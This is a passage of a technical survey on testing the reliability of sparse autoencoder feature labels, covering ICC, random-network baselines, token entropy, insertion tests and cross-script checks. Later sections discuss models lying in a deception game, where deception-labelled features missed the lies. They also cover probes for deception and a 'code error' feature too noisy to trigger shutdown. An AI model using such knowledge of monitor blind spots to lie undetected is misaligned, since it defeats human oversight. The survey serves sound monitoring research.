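$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

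Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated scores of the same feature. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues count as good; they count values below 0.5 as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero because the usual method finds the variance between features by subtraction.

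| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explaining model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Phrasing | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

*Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia-160M, then Apertus-8B.*

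Rephrasing a label had little effect on simulation and detection scores, but fuzzing was unreliable even in this test. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could have inflated the agreement, but the values for simulation and detection were still 0.80 and 0.87 when GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases.

Drawing new passages was far more damaging. One Pythia feature got almost the same label in all five draws (e.g. "Algebraic equations, variable assignments"), but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, so the variation must have come mainly from the test passages. This would badly affect anyone who picks the best-scoring features, because the top ten for simulation, detection or purity in one draw typically shared about one feature, or none, with the top ten in another.

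The near-zero values for simulation and purity may be too low, because the average scores also shifted between draws. On Pythia, the mean simulation score was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another, and on Apertus the same two draws gave 0.46 and −0.13. Independent random samples for so many features should give nearly equal means, so something probably changed for all the features at once. The ICC counts such a shift as noise, even though the shift doesn't change how the features rank. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations suggests that removing the shift would raise the reliability of both scores to 0.12 at most, which is still poor.

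Small tests are another likely cause. The detection test has 20 passages per feature, so one changed verdict moves the score by 0.05, about as much as the standard deviation between features. For simulation, van der Ben and colleagues describe predictions for every token, but their printed prompt has the model give one number per text. If they used it as printed, each score is a correlation over a handful of values. A longer test might be much more reliable.

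They also compared three dictionary designs. In seven of eight cases, the design accounted for 0% to 3% of the variance due to the five sources they studied. In the eighth, detection on Apertus, it accounted for 15%. Corpus and draw together accounted for 37% to 88%. These shares depend on how widely each source varied, and the corpora varied widely because they included source code as well as English. Still, a small difference in scores between two papers could easily come from their choice of passages.

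Van der Ben and colleagues caution that disagreement between corpora may be real, since a feature can be specific to one kind of text. But agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, which they consider too similar for this to fully explain the disagreement.

Examples from Van der Ben and colleagues show that a good score on one corpus is weak evidence of what a feature means. One Apertus feature was labelled as headings on the Pile, physical descriptions on C4, attributed statements on Wikipedia and assembly code on GitHub. The four labels have no obvious concept in common, yet their simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82. A Pythia feature was labelled as diseases and infections on Wikipedia and as computer viruses in code, again with fairly high scores. They suggest that this feature represents a broad concept of infection, but a detector for words like "virus" would explain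 the scores equally well.

### Label scores from random networks

Even a perfectly reliable score could be easy for surface features to get. Researchers can test for this with a null dictionary, which is trained on a randomised model or with some of its own parts fixed at random values. This resembles parallel analysis, in which researchers keep only the factors that exceed those from random data.

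Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first replaced all the weights with random values that had the same mean and variance as the originals. The second kept the trained vectors for individual tokens and randomised the rest, and the third was the model before training. A control kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred.

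For each dictionary, 100 random features were scored, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. Label scores therefore depended more on whether a token had the same vector each time than on whether the model had been trained.

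Features in the random networks often get labels that sound semantic. One feature's top examples all peak on the word "small", but its label begins "Adjectives describing size". Another fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label describes nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

A random network can produce such features because it passes on the structure of its input. Suppose an input $\mathbf{x}$ is a sum of a few directions, one for each item present. Write the directions as the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{D}$ and their mostly zero strengths as $\mathbf{z}$. Multiplying by any weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$ gives

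$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{W}(\mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}) = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\,\mathbf{z}$$

The directions change but the same few strengths remain, so a dictionary may still find them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that random nonlinear networks could preserve this sparse structure and might even increase it. They did not determine which effect explains the results for language models.

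### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the trained models from the random ones. Token entropy describes how widely a feature's activity spreads over different vocabulary tokens. Let $A_t$ be the feature's total strength on token $t$ across its top examples. With logarithms to base 2, the measure is

$$p_t = \frac{A_t}{\sum_s A_s}, \qquad H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

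A feature that fires only on "wait" has an entropy of 0. If another feature's total strength is 8 on "wait", 4 on "no" and 4 on "actually", the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the entropy is 1.5. Lin and colleagues used the same formula to measure a feature's reach over the preceding text instead.

In the trained models, average token entropy rose in later layers. In the random ones, it was generally lower and did not rise with depth. The features of the largest model show why the average label score did not reflect this difference. In the random versions, features that fired on more kinds of token tended to have lower label scores. The trained model also had features with both high entropy and high scores, meaning one label described them well even though they fired on many different tokens.

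High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature depends on meaning, since the control had the highest entropy and nearly useless labels. A feature for the first word of each line would also fire on many tokens. Low entropy can mislead too. A feature that fires on "bank" only in its financial sense depends on meaning but has an entropy of 0. Because "wait", "Wait" and "WAIT" may be separate tokens, a feature equally active on all three can have an entropy of about 1.6 even though they are the same word.

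### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues, whose experiment with artificial features showed that good reconstruction can hide poor recovery, also built null dictionaries for real models. They kept the language model intact and restricted the dictionary in one of three ways:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions stay at random values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
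- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine which inputs activate a feature stay random, while the threshold and the feature's direction can learn.

In their headline results, these baselines score 0.87 on the label test, against 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. The scores are 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The label test is a form of detection that uses 100 passages for each of 200 features. Sparse probing predicts a property of a text, such as its language, from very few features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) explains that high accuracy here suggests concepts line up with small numbers of features. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts stay the same.

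The three headline figures come from more than one baseline. The following results are for one design (BatchTopK) on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

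The frozen decoder comes close in probing but not in editing, while the soft-frozen decoder comes close in editing but not in probing. Across all the models and layers Korznikov and colleagues tested, the fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. In layer 19 of the same model, the probing gap for this design widened, with a score of 0.81 against 0.76 for the best baseline. Korznikov and colleagues use the word "match" for these results, which is too strong for many of the comparisons, though the gaps are often small.

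The near-tie in label scores is also less surprising given that a label describes when a feature fires. The encoder determines this, and both versions of the frozen decoder still train the encoder. The frozen encoder is the relevant baseline for label scores, and it did much worse, with about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

Soft-frozen directions can also align with other directions much more closely than random ones do. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach about 0.6 with almost any other direction, while two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the reachable similarity to about 0.3. The editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, so these scores do hold up under severe restrictions.

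Probing is also weak because it picks the best feature from a very large set. With 100 passages, a chance correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The Gemma dictionaries have 73,728 features, and even if all of them were unrelated to the concept, the largest correlation would be roughly 0.4. Anyone who searches a dictionary for a feature that matches a concept has the same problem and needs to check the best match on fresh passages.

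### What a near-tie proves

When a null dictionary scores as well as a trained one, the score alone cannot show that the model learned those features in training. The null dictionary's labels may still be accurate. A feature in a random network can detect the word "small", and a scorer can correctly confirm that it does, but this does not justify concluding that the model represents a concept of size.

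A near-tie also doesn't show that the trained model's features are meaningless. Heap and colleagues make this point about their own results, and their entropy measurements support it. The two dictionaries may contain different kinds of features that are equally easy to label.

A random network is a useful baseline for separating surface features from semantic ones because it preserves the structure of its input, whereas pure noise would be too easy to beat. If a feature labelled "backtracking" scores no higher than single-word features from a random network, surface form is enough to explain its score.

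Better scores may distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared features from image models with concepts that people had marked in the pictures. Scores based on how well the two matched fell sharply for untrained dictionaries and random activations, while one common automatic score barely changed.

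### A procedure for checking label scores

Before relying on a label score, a researcher can take these steps:

1. Fix the corpus, the labelling model and the number of test passages, and keep the passages used for labelling out of the test.
2. Draw new passages at least five times, repeat the labelling and scoring, and compute the ICC. Van der Ben and colleagues advise caution if it is below 0.5, or if the top features in different draws overlap less than twice as much as chance would produce.
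3. Score shuffled labels and simple rules that ignore the label on the same passages.
4. Train null dictionaries with the same text, size and sparsity, at least one on a randomised model and one with a frozen encoder.
5. Compare individual features with null features of similar token entropy, as well as comparing the averages.

If the ICC is low, averaging over draws can help. The Spearman–Brown formula from psychology gives the reliability of an average over $k$ draws when a single draw has reliability $R$:

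$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

For detection on Pythia, $R$ was 0.18, so an average over five draws would have a reliability of about 0.52, and reaching 0.75 would take 14 draws. If $R$ is zero, averaging does not help, and the test itself has to change. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) measures a different kind of repeatability that new draws of passages cannot reveal: the probability that a feature reappears when someone retrains the dictionary from another random seed.

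*SAE-Audit* (2026) compares whole groups of features by selecting equally many from the trained and random dictionaries and using a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether scores in one group tend to be higher. To judge a single feature, a researcher should see where its score falls among those of the null features. Suppose two features are both labeled "backtracking". The first scores 0.90 and fires only on "wait" and "Wait", and 40 of 100 null features with similarly low entropy score at least as high. The second scores 0.80 and fires on many different tokens, and only 1 of 100 null features with similar entropy reaches that score. The evidence that the label describes something the model learned is stronger for the second feature, despite its lower score, though it may still follow a style of writing rather than backtracking. A researcher who found it by screening 1,000 features should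 require it to pass again on new passages, because about 10 would pass the same cutoff even if all 1,000 behaved like null features.

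## Testing whether surface form alone switches the feature on

A feature that outscores null features may still respond to a style of writing. Checks that need no new text settle the simplest cases. In other cases, a researcher has to vary the text and see whether the feature responds to its wording or its meaning.

### Cheap screens

One screening test runs the model on each vocabulary token in isolation and records how strongly each feature activates. Many models produce unusual activations at the first position of a text, so putting a neutral word before each token is safer. With that extra word, testing every feature in the dictionary on a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens takes only about half a million tokens of computation.

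A "backtracking" feature might have a highest strength of 100 on reasoning text. If "wait" alone gives 90, the feature barely depends on context. If no single token gives more than 5, it is not a single-word detector, though it may still detect a phrase such as "hold on". Testing the common sequences of up to six tokens that Dooms and Wilhelm collected would extend the screen to short phrases.

Token concentration measures reliance on a few tokens in running text. Ma and colleagues rank tokens by a feature's average strength on them, take the top 30, and compute the share of the feature's total activity that falls on those tokens:

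$$C = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{top 30}} A_t}{\sum_t A_t}$$

$A_t$ is the feature's total strength on token $t$, as in the definition of token entropy. For features that were more active on reasoning text than on web text, the average $C$ ranged from 0.40 to 0.71, depending on the model, the layer and the reasoning dataset.

A concentration of 0.6 is striking if the 30 tokens make up 2% of the text, but much less so if they make up 40%. Repetitive text can therefore raise $C$. In all seven combinations of model and layer, features chosen on answers to general questions had a higher average $C$ than features chosen on mathematics. But in five of the seven, fewer of the general-question features responded when Ma and colleagues inserted their top tokens into other text. Concentration can help decide which features to test first, but it can't replace the insertion test.

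### Reading the promoted tokens from the weights

The weights also show which tokens a feature makes the model more likely to write. Liu and Deng multiply the feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, after the model's usual final rescaling, by the vector $\mathbf{u}_t$ that the model uses to score token $t$ as the next token:

$$s_{i,t} = \mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{d}_i) \cdot \mathbf{u}_t$$

They then check whether the ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and whether the scores concentrate on a few tokens. On average across layers, 24.0% of features in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama-3.1-8B meet all three criteria. About a quarter of the Gemma features therefore directly predict a cluster of output tokens.

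The share of features that pass all three criteria, a quarter here, depends largely on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median of a single layer, so half of that layer's features pass each criterion by design. About 50% of Gemma features pass all three criteria when the cutoffs are loosened to the 25th percentile, and about 10% pass when they are tightened to the 75th.

The predicted effects are real, however. Liu and Deng removed individual features at the point where they fired most strongly and measured the change in the model's score for the top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer. A change of 1 changes the token's odds by a factor of about 2.7. Removing a comparison feature that fired at the same place and had a direction of similar length changed the score by only 0.02 to 0.13.

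Liu and Deng call the features that pass "semantic" and the rest "non-semantic". In most layers of both Gemma models, the non-semantic features have stronger links, on average, to the next layer's attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text. The same is true in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, but in its early layers, features tied to input tokens can have the stronger links. The groups overlap heavily, so these averages are a poor guide to any one feature.

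The tokens a feature promotes also do not show when it fires. For example, a feature that promotes "wait" might fire at the full stop before the word, and only when the preceding step contains a mistake. Judged by its weights, it would look like a word feature, even though its firing depends on meaning.

### Inserting a feature's top tokens into ordinary text

The main test of surface form puts the suspected cues into text that lacks the concept. Ma and colleagues did this in six models:

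1. They took 1,000 reasoning passages and 1,000 passages of general web text, each 64 tokens long. The reasoning came either from worked mathematics or from answers to general questions.
2. They recorded each feature's highest strength in every passage and computed an effect size, Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. They kept the 100 features with the largest $d$.
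3. For each of these candidates, they listed the tokens, pairs and triples on which it was strongest on average.
4. They inserted a few of these into 500 web passages in eight different ways. For example, they put three tokens at the start, spread them through the text, or added them together with the words that usually precede them.
5. They computed $d$ again, this time between web passages with and without the insertions, and classified the feature by its largest shift.

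A shift of at least 0.8 counts as large, 0.5 to 0.8 as medium and 0.2 to 0.5 as weak. Features with a shift below 0.2 count as "context-dependent". The ranges in the table cover the different layers and both kinds of reasoning text.

| Model | Large shift | Any shift of 0.2 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23–54% | 45–83% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39–66% | 72–90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25–46% | 59–77% |
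| Llama-3.1-8B | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6–8% | 43–46% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1–2% | 43–56% |

Across all 22 of Ma and colleagues' configurations, including two that ranked the candidates by other measures, 43% to 96% of features responded. They report 45% to 90% for the 22, but that range covers only the 14 main configurations, which are the first three rows.

These totals include many weak shifts. Across the 14 main configurations, 74% of the candidates responded: 44% with a large shift, 12% with a medium one and 18% with a weak one. A feature can show a weak shift and still be barely active. If its strength on web passages averages 10 with a standard deviation of 50, raising the average to 20 gives a $d$ of 0.2, even if the feature reaches 1,000 on reasoning text. In the Gemma-2 models, nearly all the responses were weak or medium.

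Ma and colleagues also compared activation strengths for layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B. Insertion raised the mean on web text from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. It raised the median from 26 to 69, only about a third of the way to the 144 on reasoning text.

The shifts are unlikely to be due to chance, because 500 passages per condition would rarely produce a $d$ of 0.2 by luck, even with eight attempts. It is harder to rule out that the inserted tokens caused the shifts by disrupting the text. In the same configuration, putting the tokens at the very start worked best for 69.7% of features, and activations are also least typical at the start of a text. Ma and colleagues report no control with unrelated tokens. Inserting three random words in the same places would show how much of the shift comes from the disruption.

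The selection criterion also favours features of style. A candidate needed an AUC of at least 0.6 for telling reasoning passages from web passages. If a feature fires on a share $q$ of the reasoning passages and never on web text, its AUC is $(1+q)/2$, so it has to fire on at least 20% of the reasoning passages. A perfect detector of backtracking would fail if fewer than one in five of the 64-token reasoning passages contained any. The criterion therefore favours whatever is widespread in the reasoning text, which is often its phrasing. For the Gemma-3 models, the 100 candidates from mathematics and the 100 from general questions shared only 11 to 32 features, as one would expect if many responded to the style of one collection.

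### Searching for counterexamples

In the 14 main configurations, 364 candidate features did not respond to inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to examine up to 20 per configuration, 248 in all. Gemini received each feature's top tokens and several strongly activating passages, and proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. In each round, it then wrote five non-reasoning passages containing the pattern and five pattern-free paraphrases of reasoning passages.

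A text counts as a false alarm only if it activates the feature above 50% of its highest strength on reasoning text, and as a miss only if the activation stays below 5% of that strength. After at most ten rounds, Gemini judges the feature based on all the evidence.

None of the 248 features qualified as a reasoning feature, and Gemini rated its confidence as high for 236 of them. Another 126 analyses in the remaining configurations also found none. Counterexamples were often easy to find, since 115 of the 153 features whose search lengths Ma and colleagues report needed one or two rounds of searching.

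Some of the patterns are very specific. One feature fires on "I" in the phrase "First, I need to", whether the text is about AI or about coring an apple. Another fires on words such as "separately" and "individually", including in a passage about wrapping china.

The counterexamples vary in quality. In one supposedly non-reasoning passage, a prisoner works out how to escape through a ventilation shaft, and in another, someone determines whether a car's tyres need air. A feature for planning should fire on both. Some paraphrases also lose the reasoning they should preserve. In one case, a plan for an answer about the ethics of AI becomes a bare statement that the main risks lie in data collection.

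Other examples are more convincing. A feature that responds to nouns such as "process" and "topic" did not activate on a paraphrased subtraction that still explained why one must borrow. But the false-alarm passages had asterisks around the nouns, so formatting may have contributed to the activation.

That no feature passed is therefore good evidence against the label "reasoning" for many of these features, but weaker evidence that the dictionaries contain no reasoning features. The definition and the search are both strict, so running the same search on a feature with a well-supported meaning would show whether any feature can pass.

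Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with three of the candidates, adding each direction at twice the feature's highest strength. On AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the model solved eight without steering and eight, six and three with it. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 13.6% and 20.2% respectively. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the two larger drops suggest general damage to the model's output. The study used only one strength besides the baseline, and Ma and colleagues do not treat steering performance as a reliable sign of what a feature represents.

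### When an inserted word is fair evidence

If inserting a word activates a feature, that counts against a semantic label only if the concept is still absent from the text. Inserting "Golden Gate Bridge" into a recipe should activate a Golden Gate Bridge feature, because the recipe now mentions the bridge. The test is fair for many reasoning cues, since adding "therefore" to a page about gardening doesn't create a deduction. It is unfair for "refund" and a feature labelled "refund request", because adding the word may introduce a request. "Wait" is an intermediate case, because a model that reads it may reasonably expect a correction to follow.

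The census by Wang and colleagues allows for this overlap, since its instructions accept that related words may accompany a concept.

A better test keeps the word and changes its meaning. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in half of the pairs and different senses in the other half, such as the "space" that astronauts walk in and the "space" between someone's teeth. They checked whether the same feature was the strongest on the shared word in both sentences. A good dictionary should have the same strongest feature when the senses match and different ones when they don't.

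The dictionaries generally separated different senses better in deeper layers. Minegishi and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 small, and by default they trained their dictionaries on sentences from the same collection as the test, which may inflate the results. Looking only at the strongest feature can also mislead, because a detector for the word "space" could be the strongest feature in both sentences while a weaker one separated the senses.

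A researcher can test a single feature by using the same word in different senses. A feature labelled "outer space" should fire on "space" in 100 sentences about astronauts but not in 100 sentences about gaps. A language model can help write such sentences. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, includes instructions for inserting a given word into a text so that it conveys one concept and avoids a contrasting one. The word must go in the middle, which avoids unusual activations at the start, and the length should stay about the same.

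Many words have only one common sense, but they can still be tested in sentences that quote or negate them. Quotation is the cleaner test because "the word *forgery* has seven letters" involves no forgery. "The signature was not a forgery" is still about forgery, so a feature for the topic should fire on it, while a feature for actual forgeries should not. Anyone who labels a feature "forgery" has to specify which of these the label means.

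### Meaning spread over several features

A concept may also be spread over several features, a possibility that Ma and colleagues explicitly leave open. If five features each fire on a different fifth of all deceptive passages, together they cover every passage, but each would fail if tested separately because it misses 80% of them.

Classifiers that use many features at once give some support to this idea. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared deception probes on dictionary features of Gemma-2-27B with probes on the raw activations at the same depth. The dictionary probes' average scores were mostly equal to or slightly lower than those of the raw probes. The dictionary therefore preserves whatever the raw probes use, though that could include wording as well as deception.

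A combination of features needs the same checks for surface form as a single feature. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. Plots of all its feature activations separated the responses that made a trade from the refusals. But the features that differed most had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". A response that places an order is likely to contain such fields, so the plots may separate structured orders from prose.

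### Matched negatives for "deception"

A matched negative is a passage that resembles a positive example as closely as possible but lacks the concept. One might claim, for example, that a feature fires when a text describes one person trying to deceive another.

| Type of passage | Example | Should it fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Deception with a cue word | Mara lied to the auditor about the invoices. | Yes |
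| Deception without a cue word | Mara told the auditor the invoices had burned. They were in her desk, where she had put them that morning without telling anyone. | Yes |
| Honest mistake | Mara told the auditor the invoices had burned. They were in her desk, where a colleague had put them that morning without telling anyone. | No |
| Secrecy without a falsehood | Mara refused to tell the auditor where the invoices were. | No |
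| Another sense of the word | The invoices lie on the auditor's desk. | No |
| Quotation | The auditor looked up "deceive" in a dictionary. | No |
| Negation | Mara did not lie to the auditor about the invoices. | No, unless the claim covers the topic of deception |

The second and third rows differ only in who moved the invoices. Because a feature's activation on a token depends only on the text up to and including that token, its activations are identical in both rows until "she" or "a colleague". Researchers should therefore compare activation strengths from those words on, since the highest strength in the whole passage might come from "burned" in both. The details should also vary between pairs, or "colleague" becomes a new cue for honesty.

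The table covers descriptions of deception, but using a feature to monitor a model's own lies requires testing a different claim on different passages. DeLeeuw and colleagues placed models in a game where lying about their team helped them win. In a Gemma dictionary, features with labels such as "deception and manipulation" did not fire during most of the lies, while one labelled "secrecy in interactions" fired reliably. The statement "I am a Snail" contains no word about deception and is a lie only if the player is secretly on another team. The matched negative is the same statement made by a player who is on the Snail team. A feature that passed every row of the table but failed this test would be a semantic feature for the topic of deception but a poor lie detector.

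Each row needs enough passages to estimate a rate. If none of 100 independent negatives of one type activates the feature, the true false-alarm rate for that type could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Separate results for each row are more useful than an average, which can hide a complete failure on honest mistakes if the other negatives are easy.

### Matched negatives for "code error"

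"Code error" can mean a fault in a program or the message that the fault produces. Neuronpedia labels one Llama-3.1-8B feature "occurrences of error messages related to code execution". If that label is right, the feature should not activate on a faulty program that nobody has run. The table uses "code error" to mean a fault that keeps a program from doing what its description requires.

| Type of passage | Example | Should it fire? |
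|---|---|---|
| Fault without error words | A tidy function called `average` that divides by `len(xs) + 1` | Yes |
| Fault with an error message | The same function, followed by the output of a failed test | Yes |
| Error words in correct code | A working function that includes `raise ValueError("empty list")` | No |
| Error message in prose | A manual page that explains what a `TypeError` is | No |
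| Correct but untidy code | A working function with uneven spacing and one-letter names | No |

Code also allows a stricter design. The sample variance of $n$ numbers divides by $n-1$, and the population variance divides by $n$. Pairing each description ("sample" or "population") with each divisor gives four short programs, two right and two wrong. Identifying the right ones requires both the description and the code, so a feature that separates right from wrong must combine the two. Before testing the feature, a researcher should check that the model can distinguish the right programs from the wrong ones. If it can't, the feature's failure to do so is not evidence about the dictionary.

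The proportions of correct and incorrect programs also matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.821 for a feature that detects incorrect code and 0.504 for one meant to detect correct code. F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are right, with recall, the share of actual cases detected. The second feature responded to tidy formatting and activated on many faulty programs that had it, which is why the table includes the last row.

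The difference between the two scores is weak evidence that one feature is more reliable than the other. The correct-code feature had a precision of 0.362, so unless it did worse than chance, at most about 36% of the programs were correct. If both scores come from the same programs, labeling every program incorrect would give an F1 of at least 0.78, close to the 0.821 of the apparently reliable feature. Both features had an AUC of only about 0.6. A test set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs would make the two scores comparable.

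If a feature will trigger an alarm, the matched negatives should be judged at the alarm's threshold, even if that is far below the feature's maximum activation. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that nobody could use Claude 3 Sonnet's "code error" feature to shut down an AI, because it also fires on many other things. The feature's strongest examples may all contain real errors while its weaker ones do not.

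## Testing whether the feature survives a change of wording, script or language

This test changes a text's wording, script or language but keeps its meaning, whereas matched negatives keep the words and change the meaning. A semantic feature should fire on every version that the claim about it covers, while a feature that responds to a surface cue should stop firing when that cue is removed. As with the refund feature, each version rules out only the cues it removes.

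Most changes of form also change the meaning slightly. Serbian is useful for avoiding this because people write it in both the Cyrillic and the Latin alphabet, and a fixed table converts Cyrillic into Latin without loss. The word for "cat" is "мачка" in Cyrillic and "mačka" in Latin. Changing the script gives the model different tokens but keeps the language, wording and meaning the same.

### How many features two renderings share

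The 300 sentences in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, each in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts, come from news, educational and travel texts. The study ran Gemma-3-27B on every version, paraphrase and unrelated partner, took the activation at the last token and listed the features that fired there. If $F(s)$ is that list for text $s$, the overlap between two texts is the Jaccard index:

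$$J(s, s') = \frac{|F(s) \cap F(s')|}{|F(s) \cup F(s')|}$$

Suppose two texts each activate 22 features, about the average at layer 31, and share 11 of them. Together they activate 33 different features, so the overlap is 11/33, or 0.33. The table gives averages over all 62 layers.

| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian sentence in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 |
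| Wording | English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian sentence, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

Higher overlap means a change had less effect, so script mattered least and language most. For lists of equal length, an overlap of 0.39 means the two texts share about 56% of their features, and 0.13 means about 23%. The overlap for shared meaning alone peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers.

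The gap between 0.39 and 0.13 is good evidence that the dictionaries contain features that depend on content. It does not show whether those features track what a sentence states or only its topic, because unrelated sentences differ in both. A feature for budgets would raise the overlap, but it would fire equally on a sentence saying that a committee approved a budget and one saying that the committee rejected it.

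Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, had tested the idea in March on a smaller scale, with 30 sentences, their paraphrases and 30 unrelated sentences. Averaged over five Gemma 3 models, the overlap was 0.58 for the same Serbian sentence in two scripts and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. The results for each model can also be used for Campbell and Fiske's harder comparison, between texts that share only their meaning and texts that share only their form. The last two columns average the two Serbian scripts.

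| Model size | Same sentence, other script | Paraphrase, same script | Unrelated sentence, same script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| 1 billion | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 4 billion | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 12 billion | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 27 billion | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

In the smallest model, two unrelated sentences in the same script share almost as many features as one sentence written in two scripts. In the largest model, the two versions of one sentence share far more features than the unrelated sentences do. Karne concludes that changing the script disturbs the features less than paraphrasing does, but this holds only for models with at least 4 billion parameters.

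Both studies measure features at the last token, which in ordinary sentences is usually a full stop. The two scripts share that token but almost none of the tokens before it. Unrelated sentences end the same way, so the full stop can't explain the gap between related and unrelated text, but it probably raises all the figures.

### Miss rates for single features

Half of a list can survive a translation while the one feature that a monitor relies on disappears. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* therefore also tested features one at a time, in three steps:

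1. It collected every pair of a feature and a sentence in which the feature fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase.
2. It took the features' labels from Neuronpedia and kept those that a language model classified as describing content, not form.
3. It checked whether the feature also fired on the English paraphrase, the Russian original and the two Serbian versions. Each failure counted as a miss.

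| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

A feature's label does not show whether the feature survives a change of script. A feature at layer 40 labelled "mice" fired on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a remark about diabetic mice but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version.

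How the study chose its candidates affects these figures in two directions. The English paraphrase and the Russian original both reword a sentence on which the feature had already fired, an advantage that neither Serbian version has, so the roughly fourfold gap between English and Serbian at layer 53 is an upper bound. But every candidate had already fired in two languages, which excludes features that work only in English, so a content label picked at random from the dictionary would probably do worse in Serbian than the table suggests.

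The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is cleaner because the features were selected without using either script. At layer 53, the features missed the same content 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin script (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48), while at layer 16 there was no clear difference. The layer 53 ratio was nearly the same with labels from a different model, and the difference remained without the filter for content labels.

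Some of the misses in this table are sentences that don't contain the labelled concept. In the study's hand check of 60 misses, the labels described the features' top examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. One feature labelled "historical events", for example, missed a sentence about a photographer who died in hospital. The 34.6% can't simply be scaled down to allow for this, because the concept may be absent just as often from the sentences on which the feature did fire, and those would have to be checked too.

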